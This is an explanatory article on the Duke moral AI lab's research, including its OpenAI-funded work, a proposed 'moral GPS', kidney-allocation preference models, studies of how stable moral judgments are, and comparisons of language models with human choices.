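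Next, the user inspects the model and changes it. Suppose a doctor's choices produce a model that favours younger patients, patients with children and, to her surprise, patients who drink less. She decides that drinking should not count and takes it out. On Schaich Borg's account, she gains twice. The model becomes more accurate, and she becomes clearer about what she thinks and why. (The user on the slide exclaims, "I didn't know I thought that!")

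Users do all this when they are calm and have time to think. Months later the doctor, tired at the end of a shift, picks the lighter drinker over a patient with two children. The tool shows her what her "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would think is right, and marks her choice as a poor fit with the model she said she wanted to use. She can then change her mind, keep her decision, or revise the model.

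The problem with the claim about accuracy is that if drinking really does sway the doctor, removing it makes the model worse at predicting her choices, even though the model now represents her values better. The OpenAI grant was for predicting judgments, and researchers can check those predictions against what people go on to say. A moral GPS is supposed to capture the judgments that people endorse, and there is no such simple check for that. A tool could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

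It's also debatable whether people always judge better when they are calm. Someone angry about an injustice may have noticed something they would overlook while calmly answering a questionnaire. And knowing what is right may not be enough to make someone do it, as Schaich Borg had learned from her work with psychopaths. The tool would be most useful to people who already want to act on their values but are tired, rushed or upset.

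The lab has applied the approach to kidney allocation and is extending it to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions. Schaich Borg also hopes the work will benefit science, because if the models of many different people share the same mechanisms, those mechanisms may reveal something new about how the brain makes moral judgments.

### The argument of the 2024 book

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer presented their ideas to a general audience in *Moral AI and How We Get There*, which Pelican Books published in 2024. Their working title was *Moral Questions About Artificial Intelligence*. According to heise online, they discuss in the book how to make AI safe and fair, and argue that AI could also serve as a kind of moral compass that helps people make better decisions, such as who should receive a kidney.

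The argument starts from the premise that people judge badly when they are ignorant, biased or tired, and that AI systems can cause harm if they ignore human values. Schaich Borg writes in her slides, "Both AI and human moral judgment need some help." She proposes that people could teach machines what people value, and machines could remind them of it.

The three authors do not think that better software will be enough to ensure that people use AI ethically. Schaich Borg writes in the slides that technical tools "are not sufficient on their own", and she refers her audience to the book for the other things society needs to do. For example, a hospital could own a good moral GPS and never use it, and a company could use one to defend decisions it had already made for other reasons. According to heise online, Schaich Borg's website quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that if we cannot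 get AI to respect human values, we should accept that it can be of only limited use to us.

### Whose morality?

People disagree about morality, so someone has to decide whose views the computer should learn. The students who built the lab's survey website called this the "Pluralism Problem", according to Duke Bass Connections. The lab and colleagues at Duke Kunshan University in China later surveyed representative samples of people in China and the United States to compare how they judge uses of AI in medicine, law, business, education, transport and the military. They found differences and planned a second study to explain them.

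A moral GPS avoids much of the problem by giving each user a separate model. On its page about the lab's earlier project, the Templeton World Charity Foundation says that morality is "a very personal matter", so the AI will not take the same path for everyone, but "we will have a basic safeguard in place". These two ideas are in tension, because a safeguard has to rule something out for everybody, while a purely personal model rules out only what its owner already rejects. If a user believes, on calm reflection, that foreigners have a weaker claim to treatment, the tool will remind him to act on that belief.

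Personal models also do little for decisions that bind other people. A manager's moral GPS might make her promotions more consistent, but the employees she turns down never agreed to her values. A kidney exchange needs a single policy for all its patients. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, argue for individual models because the 20 people they interviewed reasoned so differently. But they warn that a combined model cannot represent a population if the individual models behind it are wrong. They suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, in which people discuss a policy until they reach agreement. Members can change each other's minds, which they cannot do by filling in separate surveys.

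### Opinion and justification

Even if everyone agreed, predicting what people think would not show that they are right. A program might predict perfectly that a hospital committee will pass over heavy drinkers, but the committee would still have to ask whether doing so is right.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the fullest reply in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, published in 2021, shortly before the grant began. They compare three ways of building morality into AI. A top-down system starts from general principles and applies them to cases, and a bottom-up system starts from judgments about cases and looks for patterns. They prefer the third, a hybrid with several steps, which they illustrate with kidney allocation. The lab's kidney surveys had already combined the top-down and bottom-up approaches in a simple way, by asking about features before cases.

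The hybrid is meant to correct judgments as well as copy them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that nearly everyone thinks moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias, including many people who deny that there are objective moral facts. People criticise others for these failings, even if they overlook them in themselves. So a program that corrects for them does not impose an outside standard on anyone. When two sides accuse each other of bias or ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the best way to settle the matter is to predict what each side would judge without them.

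This is a good reply to part of the objection. Someone who ranks a patient low because they misread her prognosis makes an error by their own standards, and a program that catches it gives them a reason to reconsider. But nobody can observe what a person would think if they were free of ignorance and bias, so researchers cannot check whether the prediction is right. Two well-informed, unbiased people may also disagree about how much age should matter, and the method cannot resolve that disagreement.

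Sinnott-Armstrong had earlier demanded independent confirmation of moral intuitions, which raises a harder problem. A moral GPS compares one of a person's judgments with that person's other judgments. It can catch a lapse, but if all of the person's judgments are biased in the same direction, the model will be too.

Even choosing which judgments an AI system should learn from is a moral decision. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ask whether the system should follow a person's latest preferences, earlier ones or some combination when they differ. Someone who considers fewer facts about the patients in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired. The choices alone do not show which, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

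Sinnott-Armstrong has also worked on a use of prediction to which this objection largely doesn't apply. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to guess which treatment the patient would want. Duke University lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote defending a "personalized patient preference predictor", a program that would help them guess. The relatives are trying to find out the patient's own wishes, so an accurate prediction largely answers their question, whereas in kidney allocation even a perfect prediction of the committee's opinion leaves the moral question open.

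### Handing over the decision

People may also defer to the tool instead of thinking for themselves. According to the project's Templeton World Charity Foundation page, moral algorithms "cannot replace human moral judgment" and humans must stay "in the loop". Users of a moral GPS would build the model themselves, could see its reasons and would make the final decision.

Giving people the final decision offers little protection if they always agree with the machine. One of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of following the computer's advice to "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". The lab's directors want to avoid exactly this attitude, which was not typical of the interviewees. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.

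Other researchers have also found mixed reactions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes interviews with people who had made moral judgments and then seen an AI model disagree. Some said the model had better logic and a better grasp of ethics than they did. Others who had used the same model called its decisions tyrannical and ruthless, and wondered whether its makers had finished training it. In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu, Moore and colleagues had predicted that people's reactions to such advice would differ substantially from what designers expect, and argued that developers first need to understand moral psychology better.

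The lab is well placed to study this, and in 2020 it ran an experiment on how feedback from a fake AI affects people's judgments about kidneys. A moral GPS might be harder to resist than an ordinary adviser, because it presents its advice as the user's own considered opinion. In the longer term, people might lose the ability to judge without help, as Schaich Borg had feared. The charity that had funded the lab also gave the philosopher Seth Lazar $233,680 to study that risk at the Australian National University from 2021 to 2024, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*.

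### OpenAI's money and the lab's independence

OpenAI sells AI systems, so it stands to gain if the public comes to believe that AI can handle moral questions. There is little sign in the published record that its funding has skewed the lab's results in its favour. The lab names OpenAI as a funder in its papers and in Schaich Borg's slides. The lab had been trying to predict moral judgments since 2015, seven years before the grant. Its papers are often critical of the method that OpenAI paid it to develop. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, conclude that earlier models of moral decision-making "are limited in many ways".

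None of this rules out a less visible influence, such as on the lab's choice of research questions. Neither Duke nor OpenAI seems to have published the terms of the grant. If Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he was not allowed to discuss his work, that would be evidence of a restriction. But the reports disagree about what he said, and the lab was publishing papers at the time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he sits on an AI advisory panel for Grow Therapy and that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. Judging by its name, the company would profit if people came to trust predictions of what patients want. Owning it gives him a more direct financial interest than a research grant does, and readers of his work on such predictions should know about it.

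Duke has another connection with OpenAI that is separate from the lab's "Making Moral AI" project but easy to confuse with it. In March 2025 the university announced a partnership to forecast the economic benefits of using AI in scientific research. Duke Today's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025) names its leaders as David Hoffman and Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke professor who had become OpenAI's chief economist in October 2024.

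### Conitzer's move and the lab in 2026

Conitzer had left Duke by March 2025, when the interview study listed him at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford. He kept working with the lab. He co-wrote the book and at least four of the five papers that acknowledge OpenAI's support. Hoda Heidari, also at Carnegie Mellon, became another regular co-author. The grant stayed at Duke. eWeek names Sinnott-Armstrong as its principal investigator and Schaich Borg as co-investigator. The acknowledgements in the 2025 interview study and *Moral Change or Noise?* do not list Conitzer among the authors whom OpenAI supported.

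In July 2026, just after the OpenAI grant ended, the Kenan Institute for Ethics still listed Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg as the lab's directors. It also listed grants on moral AI, neurophilosophy, moral narratives and reasons, and free will. It did not name the funders, so the moral AI grant could be the one from OpenAI or a new one.

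## What the lab learned about modelling moral judgments, 2022 to 2026

The lab's first kidney survey showed each participant each pair of patients once, and the model built on it treated the answer as that person's view. During the years of the OpenAI grant, much of the lab's research tested this assumption. The doubt about it came from a moral psychology project at the lab that began with trolley problems.

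### The same dilemma a week later

For his master's project at Duke, with Sinnott-Armstrong as his adviser, Paul Rehren studied whether people stick to their moral judgments. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), he expected judgments about trolley-style dilemmas to be less stable than agreement with general moral statements, because the dilemmas are designed to be hard, but he found that both were about equally stable. Rehren later moved to Utrecht University, and he and Sinnott-Armstrong published a fuller account, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022).

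The answer matters to philosophers because they test moral theories against judgments about cases. If someone approves of an act one week and condemns the same act the next, at least one of those judgments must be wrong, and the judgments themselves do not show which. Sinnott-Armstrong had made a similar complaint about framing effects, but those involve changes in the wording or order of the cases.

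The participants, nearly all of them in Britain, read six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the 288 people in the final sample changed their rating of a dilemma. A one-point shift may mean little, but 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. That share ranged from 8%, for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, to 20%, for diverting poisonous gas towards a single worker. More than half the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

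Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to test whether people had reversed their judgments for good reasons, such as having thought the cases over or argued about them with friends. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had already reversed between the first and second, whereas a considered change of mind should last. People who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. The researchers could not rule out measurement error, because people may take an invented dilemma less seriously than a real one.

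### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In a trolley problem, people choose whether to act or do nothing, while in the kidney surveys they choose which of two people to help. Schaich Borg's scanner study had suggested that people process these two kinds of choice differently, so the trolley results might not apply to the kidney surveys. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* checked whether they did. Its first author was Kyle Boerstler, who worked at the video game company Activision, and his co-authors included Vijay Keswani and Lok Chan at Duke and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon.

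The team recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked each to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and the team expected the other three to divide people. The analysis covers the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

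In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on the obvious pairs and 12 to 14% of the time on the contested ones. The paper's summary gives a range of about 10 to 18% for contested pairs across both studies. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

People do not seem to have switched out of carelessness. When asked to confirm each choice, those in the larger study went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. The team estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact and used the weights to score the patients. On contested pairs, the closer the two scores were, the more often the person switched. This is a correlation in a small American sample, but it is consistent with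 people wavering when a choice is difficult.

Wavering limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a doctor sees the same hard pair of patients 100 times and picks patient A 86 times and patient B 14 times, with no pattern to the exceptions. The most accurate model would predict A every time and be wrong 14 times. If half of her cases are like this one and she is 99% consistent on the rest, the highest possible accuracy over all her cases is (86 + 99) / 2, or 92.5%. A model that predicts 90% of her choices is therefore only 2.5 percentage points below the maximum.

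The team also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 74%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions, up to 600 answers each, while the daily models used only 60 answers and were therefore rougher. Even for an imaginary person who applied one fixed rule perfectly, the daily models agreed only about 88% of the time. The gap between 80% and 88% is a better guide to how much people varied, though it doesn't show whether they wavered at random or changed how they decided.

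### Letting the computer pick the questions

The choices on which people waver are also the most informative for a computer modelling their judgments. If someone always prefers a younger patient, another pair that differs only in age adds little information. A pair in which one patient is younger and the other has children shows how much each fact counts. In active learning, a form of preference elicitation, the computer picks each question to gain the most information from the answer, which can spare people a long and tedious survey.

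In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani and his co-authors point out that active learning relies on three assumptions: people's preferences stay the same throughout the survey, the computer is fitting the right kind of model, and the answers contain little noise. They used simulated deciders instead of people to test what happens when each assumption fails. Each decider normally had its own random weights for the facts about a patient and answered up to 50 questions. The team then checked the computer's predictions on 1,000 new pairs.

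The researchers compared choosing questions at random with two active methods. One selects the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks which models are still plausible and selects the question whose answer should narrow them down the most.

Both active methods beat random questions when the decider's preferences stayed the same. When the preferences changed partway through and each patient was described by five facts, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead within 20 questions. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the decider no longer had. Active learning also lost its advantage when the computer fitted a badly mistaken kind of model, such as simple weights for a decider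 who used if-then rules.

The effect of noise depended on its source. If a decider had fixed weights but sometimes erred on close calls, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither active method helped much. The ten-session study has signs of both, since people wavered most on close calls but their daily models also differed. Simulations cannot show which matters more in real people. In a later, much larger survey, the lab drew nearly all the pairs at random.

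### What people said about their choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024 to find out what kind of model would suit real people. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. Participants discussed which facts about patients should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler's study, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees also disagreed about these two pairs, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

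Almost everyone brought up age, but people who agreed that a fact mattered often used it differently. Ten of the 20 interviewees did not count every unit of a fact equally, for example because they applied thresholds. Some gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one said of losing a parent that "the suffering is enormous" whether there is one child or two. People also dismissed small differences, decided by the fact they thought most important, or counted the points in each patient's favour. For some, dependents mattered only if the patient was young, since the children would probably be young too.

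A linear model, the most common kind in this field, gives each fact a weight and adds up the results. If one dependent is worth one point, three dependents must be worth three points. No weight is right for someone who cares only whether there are any dependents, because a weight large enough to separate none from one will exaggerate the difference between one and three. If-then rules handle thresholds better, but each person would need their own set, and covering every case might take an unmanageable number of rules.

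Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. One said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then noticed that he or she was using them as a sign of quality of life. A survey that recorded only the choice would have missed the change.

Interviews have a weakness too. Cushman and colleagues had cautioned that people may invent a rule after making a judgment, and these interviewees may have done so. Many said that weighing the facts and adding them up was closest to what they did, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not how much more.

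### A model that allows for shortcuts

The team responded with a new kind of model, which they describe in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Cyrus Cousins at Duke was the paper's first author. Keswani had by then moved to the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi.

The model works in two stages. It first edits each fact, for instance by ignoring it or applying a threshold. It then adds up the edited facts for each patient and compares the totals. In its basic form, the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is

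$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here a_i and b_i are the values of fact i for the two patients, h_i is the editing rule for that fact, and σ turns the difference in points into a probability. If every editing rule is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model.

Suppose someone gives one point for having any dependents and one point for waiting more than six years. Patient A has three dependents and has waited two years, while patient B has one dependent and has waited seven. Both get the point for dependents, but only B gets the point for waiting, so the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. A linear model with 0.5 points per dependent and 0.2 points per year of waiting would tie the patients at 1.9 points each.

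An editing rule can also depend on another fact, as when children count only if the patient is young. Cousins and his co-authors derive the general form from a few conditions on how people choose. One is that the order in which the patients appear should not matter. Another is that a person's choice between A and C should follow from their choices between A and B and between B and C.

They tested the model on 55 people from Boerstler's two studies and on five simulated deciders that followed rules like those from the interviews. The computer learned from 70% of each decider's answers and predicted the rest. The table gives average accuracy for the new model and some of the alternatives.

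| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear weights) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree (if-then rules) | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the new model predicted barely better than linear weights. Its lead was clearer with simulated deciders, but the team had built those to use the kind of shortcuts the model can represent. If people's wavering limits accuracy to not much above 90%, comparing accuracy may not separate the best models anyway.

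The stronger argument for the model is that it can show its user patterns in a person's judgments. In one participant's model, extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted far more than the second. Logistic regression showed neither pattern but predicted 76% of that person's choices, compared with 78% for the new model. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate but describe a person's thinking differently. The researchers had only the person's choices, so they could not confirm which description was right.

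### A change of mind or random variation?

*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the stability study on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Participants compared patients on eight facts, and six pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the pairs involved more trade-offs.

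The team then tried to separate people whose answers wavered from people whose whole approach changed. They split the participants at the median on how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and again on how well models of that person's successive sessions agreed. This put 147 people in the stable half on both measures and 153 in the unstable half on both, with about 50 in each of the mixed groups. People who were stable on both measures relied more and more on the facts they cared about most, while those who were unstable on both kept using many facts and changing how much each one counted.

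But the two measures are hard to separate. Someone who answers partly at random will produce a different model in every session, even if their values never change. The change in a model's errors over time is better evidence, because a constant level of randomness should make the model about as unreliable the next day as the next week. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model's errors increased with the number of questions since its training, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. Some of these people were probably changing how they decided, although growing carelessness could have the same effect.

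Models made more mistakes about these people, by 16 percentage points in one comparison with the most stable group. Much of that gap is unavoidable because random answers can't be predicted. It is still a drawback for a moral GPS, which would be least accurate for people with unsettled views, who may have the most use for it.

The choices alone do not show whether a computer should give more weight to these people's later answers or treat the variation as noise.

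### Language models and the same patients

Asking an existing language model would be easier than surveying people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such models match people, using the lab's scenarios and the human answers to them. The work comes from Mozilla AI and Pennsylvania State University, though John Dickerson had co-written the lab's original kidney paper.

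They tested nine models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Meta's Llama 3.3. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for current systems.

The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient had the better claim on every count. They often disagreed on Boerstler's contested pairs, where several models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. Among the eight kinds of patient from the 2020 survey, people generally put youth ahead of light drinking but would make exceptions, while many models put light drinking first. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts.

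The models also answered more uniformly than people did. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models compared. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model which always gives the same answer can hide reasonable disagreement. However, the human figure comes from many people, while each model's figure comes from asking that model repeatedly. It would be fairer to compare a model with one person who answers the same question many times, as in the lab's stability studies. The models also seldom flipped a coin when they could, whereas people often did.

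Training helped. The team trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people in the lab's indecision study, then tested the models on the same people's remaining choices. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, improved from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. After training, the models chose to flip a coin more often, but mostly where the person had not, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person had.

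### The case for machines that reason like their users

The lab's researchers drew on the interviews, the stability studies and the two-stage model to argue for a change of method in a conference paper, *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They contend that many people prefer an AI system that reasons as they would with enough time and information and can faithfully explain that reasoning, particularly when the stakes are high. In such cases, some people, organisations or governments may trust only this kind of system to act for them on its own. The paper's co-authors include Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg, Conitzer and Cousins.

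The researchers asked 150 Americans to compare three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. A majority preferred the system with human-like reasoning in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were much less likely to care how a system reasoned when it forecast the weather or scheduled meetings. The researchers may have tilted the answers by likening the human-like system to "a thoughtful, informed person" and saying that its rival's reasoning could feel "foreign". Because the systems were equally accurate, the survey also didn't measure how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning.

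In the paper, the researchers propose collecting people's reasons along with their choices and, as in the plan for a moral GPS, letting people inspect and edit the resulting model. Reasons and choices will sometimes conflict. For example, a manager may say that she values candidates from a wide range of colleges, while her choices strongly favour elite ones. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how best to resolve such conflicts.
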